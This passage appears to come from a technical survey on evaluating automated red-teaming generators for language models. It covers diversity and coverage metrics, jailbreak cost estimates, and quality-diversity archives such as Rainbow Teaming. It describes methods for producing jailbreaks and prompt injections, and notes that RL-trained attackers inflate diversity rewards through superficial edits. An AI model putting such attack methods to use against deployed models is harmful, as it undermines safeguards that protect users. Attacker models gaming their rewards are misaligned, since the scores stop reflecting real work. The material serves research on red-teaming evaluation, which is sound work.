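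The mean distance also has a ceiling. In a large batch with m equally frequent families that share nothing with each other, it equals 1 − 1/m. Going from three families to ten raises it from 0.67 to 0.90, but going from ten to a hundred raises it only to 0.99.

Another approach groups the embeddings into clusters and computes the entropy of the cluster sizes, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the batch. The exponential of H is the effective number of clusters. It equals m when the attacks are spread evenly over m clusters and falls towards 1 as they concentrate in one. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two published versions. One flattens the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map and counts the points in each square of a grid, and the other uses K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a number of clusters fixed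 in advance. Because K-means always returns the number requested, an evaluator who asks for ten clusters will get ten from generator A in the ten-family example, even though seven families are missing, because K-means will split the attacks by differences in wording.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid clustering. Their score borrows from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of species shares gives an effective number of species. In place of species, the evaluator supplies a similarity function k that equals 1 for identical items. The calculation has three steps:

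1. Compute k for every pair of the n attacks and arrange the results in an n × n matrix K.
2. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. For a valid similarity function they are never negative, and they add up to 1.
3. Compute VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all the attacks are completely different, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1. Between these extremes, the eigenvalues act as the shares of groups that the evaluator does not have to define. Unlike the mean distance, the score has no fixed ceiling, and it doubles when the number of equally common kinds of attack doubles.

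The sample size and the encoder both limit the score. A batch of 100 can't score above 100. With cosine similarity on 384-dimensional embeddings, no batch can score above 384, because at most 384 of the eigenvalues are nonzero.

### The choice of similarity decides the ranking

Suppose two attacks in the ten-family example have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The non-zero eigenvalues are then the families' shares, so the Vendi score equals the effective number of families.

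| Measured by family | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families reached | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Vendi score | 3.0 | 10 | 1.65 |
| Vendi score of order 2 | 3.0 | 10 | 1.2 |

The last row comes from a family of variants in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023). The variants differ in their order q, and a higher q gives rare kinds less weight and the most common kinds more. Order 1 is the ordinary score. Order 0 counts every non-zero eigenvalue equally and here reproduces the first row. With a graded similarity such as cosine, almost any two texts differ a little, so order 0 would count nearly every attack as a separate kind.

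Suppose similarity depends on wording instead, so that any two of A's attacks have a similarity of 0.1 because their wording varies so much, and any two of B's have a similarity of 0.9 because B uses one template. The Vendi score is then about 85 for A and 2.2 for B. This reverses the earlier ranking, although both calculations are correct. Averaging the two similarities doesn't resolve the disagreement, since A still scores higher, at about 27 to B's 7.7.

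The wording score also grows with batch size. If the pairwise similarity of A's attacks stays at 0.1, a batch of 1,000 scores about 690, even though A still uses three families.

Measuring the diversity of techniques would require a similarity function that recognises techniques. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that word counts and sentence embeddings may not capture differences in attack strategy, so they define diversity by risk category and attack style. Embedding scores and counts over the taxonomy also disagree in *AutoPI*. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to judge whether two answers are functionally equivalent, groups equivalent answers into classes, and divides the number of classes by the number of answers. With a judge that recognised attack families, this score would be 0.03 for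 A and 0.10 for both B and C. The score would halve if the batch doubled without reaching a new family, so only batches of equal size are comparable.

### Discounting attacks that share components

A red team that builds its attacks from a known list of parts can compare those parts directly, without an encoder. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) tested commercial models with combinations of 67 basic jailbreak techniques to estimate what it would cost an attacker to find one reliable jailbreak. A raw count of successes would be misleading for this purpose. Ten variants of one idea expose a target less than ten separate ideas do, because they give the attacker only one weakness to find.

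They measure the similarity of two jailbreaks u and v by their Jaccard overlap, the number of components the two share divided by the number that occur in either. Components that occur in every candidate don't count. The effective number of distinct jailbreaks is

N_eff = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤ wᵥ Rᵤᵥ

where R holds the overlaps, the lower sum runs over all pairs (including each jailbreak with itself), and wᵥ is the estimated probability that jailbreak v passes both a quick screening and a longer test of its reliability. Jailbreaks that never work have zero weight, so a large number of failures doesn't affect the result.

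For example, suppose we draw ten equally reliable jailbreaks from a larger pool. If they share no components, N_eff is 10. If all ten have the same four components and each adds one of its own, any two share four out of six, an overlap of 0.67, and N_eff is 100/(10 + 90 × 0.67), or about 1.4. Timm and colleagues then multiply their cost estimate by a redundancy factor, which is the effective number computed from the weights alone divided by N_eff. Here the factor is 10/1.4, so the estimated cost is about seven times as high as for ten unrelated jailbreaks.

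With equal weights, N_eff is 1 divided by the average similarity, where the average includes each attack's similarity to itself. For the families in the ten-family example, it gives the same values as the Vendi score of order 2.

A generator can't raise N_eff by rewording its attacks, because rewording doesn't change their components. But the method requires a complete record of those components, which a language model that writes freely doesn't provide. The method also treats any two distinct components as equally different, even if they exploit the same weakness.

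The leaderboard's raw counts show why such a correction is useful. A random search over 1,000 combinations found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, defined as those that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five risk areas. Another 500 combinations, chosen with expert guidance, yielded 385. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than found different kinds of vulnerability, because the two searches' success rates were strongly correlated across models and risk areas (rank correlation 0.93). The correlation supports this conclusion more for risk areas than for techniques, but a sixfold rise in the count is clearly not evidence of a sixfold rise in variety.

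### A diverse batch can still miss most of the attack space

Generator A would have a Vendi score of 3.0 by family whether the attack space held three families or three hundred, because the score depends only on the attacks in the batch. A second generator that reached three other families would also score 3.0, and a reader couldn't tell from the two scores that the generators together covered six families.

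Diversity and coverage can rank generators in opposite orders. C reaches all ten families and A reaches three, but C's diversity score is lower because 91 of its 100 attacks belong to one family. In related work on images, Friedman and Dieng found that GANs that captured every labelled mode of a dataset could still be less diverse than the dataset.

*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) infers coverage from a diversity score. It attacks vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The attacker, a language model, writes two prompts for each attack, one to be displayed as text in an image and one for an image generator. For each randomly selected harmful goal, Liao and colleagues trained the attacker for five steps, froze it and sampled 100 pairs of prompts. Self-BLEU was 0.447 for the image prompts and 0.443 for the text prompts. They take these scores as confirmation that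 the learned distribution "spans multiple modes rather than collapsing".

A Self-BLEU of 0.44 means the attacker wasn't copying itself word for word, but it doesn't measure how many modes the attacks cover. A single broad mode, such as one technique in a hundred different wordings, could produce that score. Several tight modes, such as techniques that each have their own fixed template, would score much higher because every attack would have near-copies in the batch.

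The training objective doesn't guarantee several modes either. The attacker maximises an evidence lower bound that includes the term −log q, which rewards it for spreading its probability. Maximising this bound is equivalent to minimising KL(q ‖ p), where q is the attacker's distribution and p is the ideal distribution over successful attacks. As in GAN training, the objective averages over the attacker's own samples, so it penalises omitting a family only slightly. If p consisted of ten equally probable families, an attacker that reproduced one perfectly and ignored the other nine would be only log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the optimum.

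Liao and colleagues gave no scores for other systems because, they explain, earlier multimodal attacks produce isolated examples or depend on fixed templates, and so can't supply many variations for one goal. They could still have scored the same attacker before training, a natural baseline because five training steps may have left most of the original model's variety in place. Two artificial batches of the same size and length would also help calibrate the score, one with a single technique in many wordings and the other with a known mixture of techniques. If Self-BLEU couldn't distinguish these two batches, it couldn't support a claim about modes.

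The most direct evidence would come from having people or a tested classifier sort only the successful attacks, about 70% of those sampled, by technique and then counting the groups. Repeating the training would show whether the same groups appear each time.

### How generators inflate the scores

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that some methods reward attackers for novelty during training. Training can then favor whatever raises the score most easily. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested four diversity rewards, some based on tokens and others on meaning, with RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns prompt injection by reinforcement learning. Measured diversity rose, but often through superficial edits to the text rather than new strategies.

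A generator can inflate both n-gram and embedding scores with irrelevant changes. An n-gram score counts any altered run of words as new, even if the change has nothing to do with why the attack works. An embedding represents the whole text, so irrelevant material shifts it too.

Padding attacks with unrelated text can raise a Vendi score more than tenfold. If a batch consists of groups that have nothing in common, its score is the effective number of groups multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within the groups. Generator C starts with a score of 1.65, and 91 of its attacks count as identical. If it pads those 91 with unrelated text until the similarity between any two of them drops from 1 to 0.5, the score within that group rises from 1 to 18.5. C's total then rises to about 23, more than twice B's score, although C still uses one technique 91% of the time.

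Failed attacks can also inflate a diversity score. A generator of random text would score very high, even though its output would be useless for attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024) therefore computes Self-BLEU, cosine distance and the Vendi score on successful attacks only, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes each item's quality in the score. Neither method would have prevented RL-Hammer's inflated score, because its edited attacks still worked.

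A score used as a reward therefore can't also serve as independent evidence of diversity. A different score is better evidence, but only if the same edits don't raise it too. A team that tries many versions of a generator and keeps the one with the highest diversity score also risks reporting an inflated score, though the risk is milder, even if it used no reward. Scores also depend heavily on how diversity is defined. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports, for one attacker, a diversity of 0.21 for the attacks as a whole and 0.56 for their style. The paper also prints sample attacks for readers to compare, because diversity is hard to measure.

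### How reliable are the encoders?

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based scores on data whose diversity they controlled. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items were spread over them (balance), and how far apart the categories were (disparity). In each test, they checked whether a score ranked five datasets of 10,000 items in their known order of diversity. One set of tests used artificial vectors, and the other used Wikipedia sentences, with article topics as categories.

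Variety is the closest of these properties to coverage because it corresponds to the number of families reached. No score responded to only one property, so a rise in any score could mean more families, a more even spread or families that lie further apart.

Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used score, did well on the artificial vectors, but its average correlation with the true order fell by about half on real sentences. On the same sentences, the average correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built over the embeddings and had the best result. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. To measure variety, they recommend Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, and MST dispersion, which is the total length of the shortest network that connects all the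 items.

The results depended on the encoder. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one encoder, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. A fourth encoder, trained to represent writing style, couldn't detect differences in topic at all. The benchmark's categories are Wikipedia topics, so it doesn't test whether an encoder can distinguish attack techniques. To test that, an evaluator would have to repeat the exercise with batches of known techniques.

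### Do the scores agree with human judgement?

Most comparisons of diversity scores with human judgement use stories and everyday sentences. They show whether a score tracks the variety that readers notice, which may not be variety in attack technique.

Studies disagree about how well diversity scores match human judgements. *NoveltyBench* (2025) reports that existing scores often correlate poorly with human judgements of content diversity, citing a 2021 study. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) found strong correlations for both word-based scores and cosine similarity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes a score based on how improbable each text is under a language model that has been given the earlier ones. On test sets with human labels, this score was between 3.7% and 21% less accurate than a sentence-embedding score at separating diverse from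 repetitive groups. One of those test sets is flawed because its repetitive groups paraphrase dramatic story endings, which are less probable under a language model than ordinary varied ones.

Human ratings also mix diversity with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. One method beat another on diversity by 31% in the human ratings but by only 10.5% in the automatic scores, perhaps because the raters gave less credit for variety when the stories were poor. Cosine distance matched the human ranking of methods less closely than the score the paper trained for the purpose. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a good score should ignore quality and give no credit for shuffled or nonsensical words. It collected its ratings from a language model, partly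 because human raters are expensive and confuse diversity with quality.

In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), three people compared datasets in pairs, and their rankings correlated strongly with DCScore, an embedding-based diversity score. The correlation was weaker when the texts in a batch began with the same words. People ignored the identical openings, which still affected the score. Generator B's attacks share a template, so a score of this kind would probably underrate the variety behind their common wording.

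Diversity scores are more reliable for comparing methods than for judging individual texts. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared word-based scores, embedding scores and ratings by a language model across five methods of creative generation. All three largely agreed on which methods produced more diverse outputs, but agreed much less on which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. The word-based scores also came close to their maximum when the language model's rating was only two or three out of five, while embedding distance kept rising up to a rating of five.

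## How much of a set of known attacks does the generator reach?

A diversity score can't reveal that generator A in the ten-family example omits seven families. To detect an omission, an evaluator needs something to compare the generated attacks with, usually a reference set of known attacks. The evaluator passes both sets through the same encoder and compares the resulting embeddings. The measures used for this comparison require samples but no likelihood, and most come from research on image generation, where the reference set consists of real photographs.

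### Why a single distance is not enough

The most popular measure for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), named after the classifier whose internal activations serve as embeddings. The evaluator computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set, and then

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

where r stands for the reference set, 9 for the generated set, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. This is the squared distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances. Lower is better, and 0 means that the means and covariances agree.

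With one-dimensional embeddings and equal means, FID is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the reference set has a standard deviation of 1. A generator with a standard deviation of 0.5 misses the outer part of the reference set, and one with 1.5 produces a lot of material outside it. Both have an FID of 0.25.

The same thing happens with real images. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) used five of the ten classes in a set of small photographs as the reference. A batch with four of those classes had about the same FID as a batch with all five plus one class from outside the reference. They also found two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49, where one produced good images of a few digits and the other produced poor images of all of them.

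Borji reports that FID also usually needs more than 50,000 samples, that smaller samples can give too high a value, and that this bias differs between generators, so even a ranking of generators may be wrong. Reference sets of attacks are often much smaller. With 100 attacks and 384-dimensional embeddings, the estimated covariance can describe variation in at most 99 directions.

### Precision and recall as a curve

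Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single distance with two quantities. Precision is the share of the generated distribution that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the generator reproduces. If P is the reference distribution and Q the generator's, Q has precision α at recall β when both contain a common part μ:

P = βμ + (1 − β)νₚ and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

Here νₚ is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. The choice of μ is free, so a generator has a whole curve of precision and recall values. For distributions over a finite list of categories, each λ above zero gives a point on the curve:

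α(λ) = Σ min(λP, Q) and β(λ) = Σ min(P, Q/λ)

In the ten-family example, generator B has a precision of 1 at a recall of 1. Generator A reaches a recall of 0.30 at a precision of 0.99, and no choice of λ raises its recall further. Generator C has a recall of 1 at a precision of 0.10, because ten of its 100 attacks, one from each family, match the reference exactly. Where precision and recall are equal, both are 0.19 for C and 0.30 for A. The curve therefore shows that C can produce all ten families but rarely produces most of them.

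Real embeddings don't come with categories, so Sajjadi and colleagues pool both sets, divide them into 20 clusters with K-means, and compare how many samples from each set land in each cluster. They repeat this several times and average the curves because K-means starts from random positions. On clothing images, VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than GANs, which fits the common view that VAEs make blurrier pictures but omit fewer kinds. In a small test on text, recall rose as a batch of sentences covered more of the five topics. This result is encouraging, but a sentence encoder can separate topics more easily than attack techniques.

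*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to generated text. It embeds human and machine texts with a language model and clusters them together to obtain two histograms, P and Q. For each mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, it computes KL(P ‖ R) and KL(Q ‖ R), converts both to values between 0 and 1, and plots one against the other. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve. Comparing with a mixture keeps the divergences finite, so A's seven missing families no longer produce an infinite value. But swapping P and Q reflects the curve without changing the area, so a generator that omits half the reference would get the same score as one that reproduces all of it and adds an equal amount of other material. The curve distinguishes these two cases, which makes it more useful than the score for evaluating coverage.

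### Neighbourhoods instead of clusters

The clustering method can fail when a generator packs many samples into a small region. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, tested it on StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. A setting called truncation restricts StyleGAN's random inputs to values near the average, which makes the faces better but more alike. As they removed truncation, precision should have fallen and recall should have risen, but both rose under the clustering method. They suggest that the samples packed together under truncation had formed clusters that contained no real images.

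*Improved Precision and Recall* drops the curve and estimates only its two extremes: how much of Q lies anywhere P can reach, and how much of P lies anywhere Q can reach. Recall takes three steps:

1. Around each generated sample, draw a ball that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour among the generated samples.
2. Treat the union of these balls as the region the generator can reach.
3. Count the share of reference samples that lie inside this region.

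Precision uses the same steps with the two sets swapped. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set k = 3 and drew 50,000 samples from each set. With full truncation, recall was now zero and precision was high, as expected. For BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand kinds of object, recall was very low on lemons and broccoli even though FID was good. Images of lemons vary so little that missing most of their variation hardly changes FID.

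These extremes don't depend on how often the generator produces each output. In one experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, so that the same face kept reappearing. Recall rose slightly because the remaining samples were further apart, which made their balls larger. A red-teaming system that replayed one old jailbreak in most of its attempts could keep a high recall in the same way.

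Other work tries to recover the frequency information. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) extends the precision-recall curve to continuous distributions. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) brings most later variants into this framework and recovers whole curves from them.

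### Density and coverage

Another problem is that an outlier has distant neighbours, so its ball is large and may contain reference samples that look nothing like it. Generator C would have this problem with k = 5, because it has only one attack in each of nine families. The fifth neighbour of each of these attacks belongs to another family, so the ball around each one could contain much of the reference set.

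Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, therefore draw balls only around the reference samples, which usually include fewer outliers. Let N be the number of reference samples, M the number of generated samples, and cᵢ the number of generated samples in the ball around reference sample i, which extends to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Then

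coverage = (1/N) × number of reference samples with cᵢ ≥ 1

density = (1/(kM)) × Σ cᵢ

Naeem and colleagues replace precision with density and recall with coverage, called k-NN coverage here to distinguish it from coverage of the attack space. When they added outliers to two sets of generated images, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, but k-NN coverage rose by less than 2%. They also gradually increased the share of zeros in a batch of handwritten digits. k-NN coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't reflect the change until zeros made up over 90% of the batch.

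k-NN coverage also has a known expected value when the generator is perfect. Take one reference attack and rank all the others, from both sets, by their distance from it. If both sets follow the same distribution, every order is equally likely. The attack counts as uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours all come from the reference set. The nearest is a reference attack with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1), the next with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on. Therefore

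E[k-NN coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)…(M + N − k)]

For large sets of equal size, this approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 at k = 5. The value depends on the sizes of the two sets but not on the encoder or the number of dimensions. With 100 reference attacks and k = 5, a perfect generator would score about 0.97 if it produced 100 attacks but only 0.61 if it produced 20. An evaluator should compare a result with the expected value for those set sizes, not with 1.

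In the ten-family example, the formula applies to each family separately, with N = 10, if every ball stays inside its own family and each generator's attacks within a family follow the same distribution as the reference attacks. Expected k-NN coverage is then 0.50 for a family with one generated attack, 0.99 for a family with 10, and practically 1 for a family with more than 30. Averaging over the ten families gives about 0.30 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.55 for C. Expected density is 1 for all three generators, so it does not show whether a generator omits families.

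B's score depends entirely on the second assumption. An encoder that is sensitive to wording would probably place B's templated attacks in one small region, far from most of the reference set, and B's k-NN coverage could then be close to zero. With a real encoder, a low score could mean that the generator misses techniques or only that it words them differently from the reference set.

Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, propose separate measures for these two problems. One detects missing regions and the other detects "mode shrinkage", in which a model reaches a region but keeps producing nearly the same thing there. They also show that if k grows with the sample size, density tends to 1 for any generator, so it's unreliable for very large samples.

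### Mismatched frequencies and the clipped measures

k-NN coverage counts a ball as covered whether it contains one generated attack or fifty, so it can miss large differences in frequency. If C ran ten times as long and produced 910 attacks in one family and ten in each of the others, its k-NN coverage would rise from 0.55 to 0.99, even though C itself would not have changed.

Fox and colleagues' analysis explains the effect. With sets of equal size, k-NN coverage roughly estimates the share of reference samples at which the generator's density is at least 1/k of the reference density. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues is similar, but measures the share below the cut-off. The cut-off is not sharp, because where the generator's density is exactly 1/k of the reference density, the ball around a reference sample contains one generated sample on average and often contains none. C gives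 nine families a tenth of their reference probability, which is below the cut-off of a fifth, but about half of the reference attacks in these families still count as covered.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give partial credit instead:

unnormalised Clipped Coverage = (1/N) Σ min(cᵢ/k, 1)

A ball now needs k generated samples for full credit. In the second step, calibration, Salvy and colleagues calculate what a perfect generator would score if a share x of its output were useless, and convert that score to 1 − x. A result of 0.4 then means the generator covers the reference as well as a batch of 40% real samples and 60% noise would.

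Ordinary k-NN coverage badly needs this correction. By Naeem and colleagues' formula, replacing half of a large perfect batch with noise lowers k-NN coverage at k = 5 only from 0.97 to 0.87. In an experiment with photographs and noise images, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage measure tested that fell in proportion to the share of noise.

| Measured by family | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
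|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recall on the precision–recall curve | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected k-NN coverage, k = 5 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Clipped Coverage, k = 5 (approximate) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.19 |

A and C swap ranks between the second and third rows, and which ranking is right depends on how many attempts a team can run. Over thousands of attempts, C will eventually produce its rare families, but A will never produce the ones it lacks. A will probably produce more families than C if the team can run only twenty attempts.

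Clipped Density, the companion measure, limits the credit for each generated sample to 1 and the radius of each ball to the median radius, which corrects some absurd results. One generator of small photographs had a density of 2.47, where a perfect match would have 1, but its Clipped Density was 0.00. Four unusual real photographs, including a nearly grey picture of a ship, each had more than 10,000 of the generator's 50,000 images in their balls.

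### How far to trust these measures

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that every current measure of this type is flawed. They ran simple tests on six pairs of measures, each with one for fidelity (the realism of individual samples) and one for diversity, using artificial data for which the right behaviour was known. Fourteen of the tests checked whether a measure did its basic job, and k-NN coverage passed five of them. But it passed both of the tests closest to the problem of missing attack families, in which a generator dropped modes either one after another or all at once.

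One failure is especially worrying for attacks. Räisä and colleagues compared two sets of points that differed completely in one dimension and were identical in many others. All twelve measures failed, most because the matching dimensions outweighed the one that differed. An attack's technique may well affect only a small part of its embedding, while its subject, length and language affect the rest. Two batches that matched in subject and style could then appear to cover each other even if they shared no technique.

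Sample size was another problem. In a test with two overlapping cubes, where the correct answer was 0.2, no measure was close to it or had stabilized with 1,000 points in each set. Many were still changing at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these measures to judge a model's absolute quality, though they can help in choosing between models.

They consider the objection that artificial tests are unrealistic, and reply that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know where it fails. For red teaming, this supports comparing two attack generators on the same reference set, with the same encoder and batch size, but it does not support an absolute coverage figure, such as 80%, for either generator.

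Salvy and colleagues designed their measures to overcome this limit and ran them through the same fourteen tests. Clipped Coverage passed seven, though Salvy and colleagues dispute one of its failures. It still failed the test with one differing dimension and both tests of sample size. Its calibration makes a score easier to interpret if the embedding is sound, but can't correct for an embedding that doesn't distinguish between attack techniques.

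The choice of encoder can change the result greatly. Naeem and colleagues evaluated generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to spectrograms. k-NN coverage was 0.020 with an encoder trained on photographs and 0.653 with an untrained, randomly weighted network. They considered the higher score more sensible because the recordings did include a variety of digits. *Exploring Precision and Recall to Assess the Quality and Diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) applies precision and recall to language models. It finds a trade-off between quality and diversity, particularly after training on instructions or human feedback, but this result also depends on the encoder.

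### Searching the generator for each known attack

In a reconstruction test, the evaluator takes each held-out example (one that neither the generator nor its developers used) and tries to make the generator produce it, rather than waiting for the generator to produce something close to it. Wu and colleagues' check on handwritten digits was a reconstruction test.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used the approach to find out what GANs leave out. They first measured which kinds of object the GAN underproduced by running a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, on real and generated pictures and comparing how much area each kind took up. They then searched for internal activations of the GAN that would reproduce individual real photographs. The reconstructions often left out people or vehicles, rather than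 drawing them badly, and filled the space with plausible background. Such omissions are hard to notice in generated pictures because each picture looks complete.

Three details decide what such a search shows about a GAN that attacks image classifiers:

- **The search may fail although a solution exists.** Running it on images that the generator itself produced shows how often this happens, since every one of them has a solution. If the search recovers 95% of those but only 60% of the known attacks, most of the gap probably lies in the generator.
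- **The solution may be a z that the generator would almost never draw.** The evaluator should check whether its length is typical of random inputs. Otherwise the test shows only that the attack is possible.
- **A close picture may no longer be an attack.** The reconstruction has to go back to the target, because the small details lost in it may have caused the failure.

Language models need a different test because a model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability, so in principle it can produce any known attack. A more useful test measures whether the model produces an attack from the same family within a realistic number of attempts. An evaluator can give the model the harmful goal of a held-out attack, sample a fixed number of attacks, and have people or a tested classifier check whether any of them uses the same technique. Naming the technique in the prompt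 would test only whether the model can carry it out when the prompt suggests it, not whether it would use it unprompted. A model that uses the technique only when the prompt names it has a gap in its search that better prompting might fix.

Public attacks also make poor held-out examples for language models, because many of them probably appeared in the training data. A model that reproduces a famous jailbreak may have memorized it. Attacks published after the model's training cutoff avoid this problem, but only if they aren't rewordings of older ones.

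### Which attacks are known, and why

Known attacks come from sources with their own rules and incentives. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) published almost 39,000 attacks by paid crowd workers. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gathered more than 600,000 prompts from a competition that gave more points for shorter prompts. The attacks in *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) come from an online game in which players try to break one another's defences.

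Each source misses some kinds of attack. Crowd workers with a few minutes per attack have little reason to try anything slow. People share prompts that are easy to copy, and a competition that rewards brevity discourages long conversations. Attackers who profit from a technique are unlikely to publish it. Older collections contain attacks that worked on models nobody uses any more. The evaluator should therefore rerun every reference attack on the current target and keep only those that still succeed.

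The composition of the reference set also affects k-NN coverage. Every reference attack has equal weight, so a technique with 500 recorded examples counts a hundred times as much as one with five. Near-duplicates make this worse, because if a jailbreak appears in more than k almost identical copies, the balls around them shrink to almost nothing and only another copy can cover them. For rare techniques, the balls can be too large. When k = 5, the ball around an attack with only three known relatives reaches into other families, so attacks of an entirely different kind may cover it. Removing duplicates, keeping k smaller than the smallest family and averaging the results by family would reduce all three effects, but the last two require a reference set already sorted into families.

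Precision also means something different for attacks than for photographs. A generated photograph far from all the real ones is usually a mistake, but an attack far from all the known ones may be a new technique that works. Precision, density and Clipped Density penalise such attacks, as likelihood does, and so does Clipped Coverage, at least with a fixed batch size. A generator that matched the reference set perfectly in half of its attempts and found new families in the other half would score about 0.5. An evaluator can find out whether an attack works by trying it on the target and having the judge assess the result, so there is no need to rely on its resemblance to old attacks.

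A high recall of known attacks is not evidence that the generator reaches unknown ones. Suppose known attacks make up a share s of the attack space, and the generator reaches a share r of them. Its coverage of the whole space then lies between

rs and rs + (1 − s)

If the generator reaches a fraction r = 0.9 of the known attacks, and those make up a fraction s = 0.5 of the space, it covers anywhere from 45% to 95% of the whole space. With s = 0.1, the range is 9% to 99%. Nobody knows s. Recall would estimate coverage of the whole space directly only if the reference set were a random sample from it, and people don't find or publish attacks at random. A generator trained to imitate public jailbreaks could have high recall on a reference set of public jailbreaks and reach no other attacks.

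Low recall is more informative than high recall. If a generator fails to reproduce a family of attacks that still works on the target, and the encoder and the search have passed their checks, the generator has a coverage gap regardless of what the rest of the attack space contains.

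## How many named kinds of attack does the generator make succeed?

Comparing embeddings requires trusting an encoder. An evaluator can instead sort attacks into named kinds and count the kinds in which the generator succeeds. This requires neither a likelihood nor a reference set, and it shows which kinds the generator has missed. A developer who learns that no role-play attack has succeeded knows what to try next, but couldn't learn this from a k-NN coverage of 0.55.

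### An archive with one place for each kind

Many red-teaming systems take their way of counting from MAP-Elites, a search algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. The designer chooses a few properties of a solution and divides the range of each into steps, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm then builds up an archive with room for one solution per cell:

1. Pick a solution from the archive and alter it.
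2. Test the new solution, give it a quality score and work out which cell it belongs to.
3. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

Ordinary optimisation would keep only the best solution overall. MAP-Elites and its relatives, known as quality-diversity algorithms, keep the best of each kind. Two numbers describe the result:

archive coverage = filled cells / all cells

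QD-score = sum of the quality scores in the filled cells

Suppose the cells are the ten families in the example and every successful attack scores 1. Generator A then has an archive coverage of 0.3 and a QD-score of 3, while B and C both have a coverage of 1 and a QD-score of 10. C has 91 attacks in family 1, but the archive keeps only one of them.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to prompts that attack language models. One axis of its grid was the risk category, such as violent crime, and the other was the attack style, such as role play or slang. Wang and colleagues kept this design in their Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming system, with 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Llama Guard 3 assigns the risk category based on the target's reply and estimates the probability that the reply is unsafe, which is used as the attack's quality score. A general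 language model, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, assigns the style.

*Rainbow Teaming* evolves a collection of prompts. Wang and colleagues instead train four small language models to write prompts, and divide the attack styles among them. Each model is given a category and a style, and its reward is the product of three probabilities: that the reply falls into the requested category, that the attack has the requested style, and that the reply is unsafe. The reward is therefore low when an attack gets an unsafe reply but misses the requested category or style.

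The table gives their results for one target, Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Source of the prompts | Archive coverage | QD-score | Average score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompts, unaltered | 12% | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 53.2 | 0.52 |
| Ruby Teaming, a successor | 82% | 74.8 | 0.59 |
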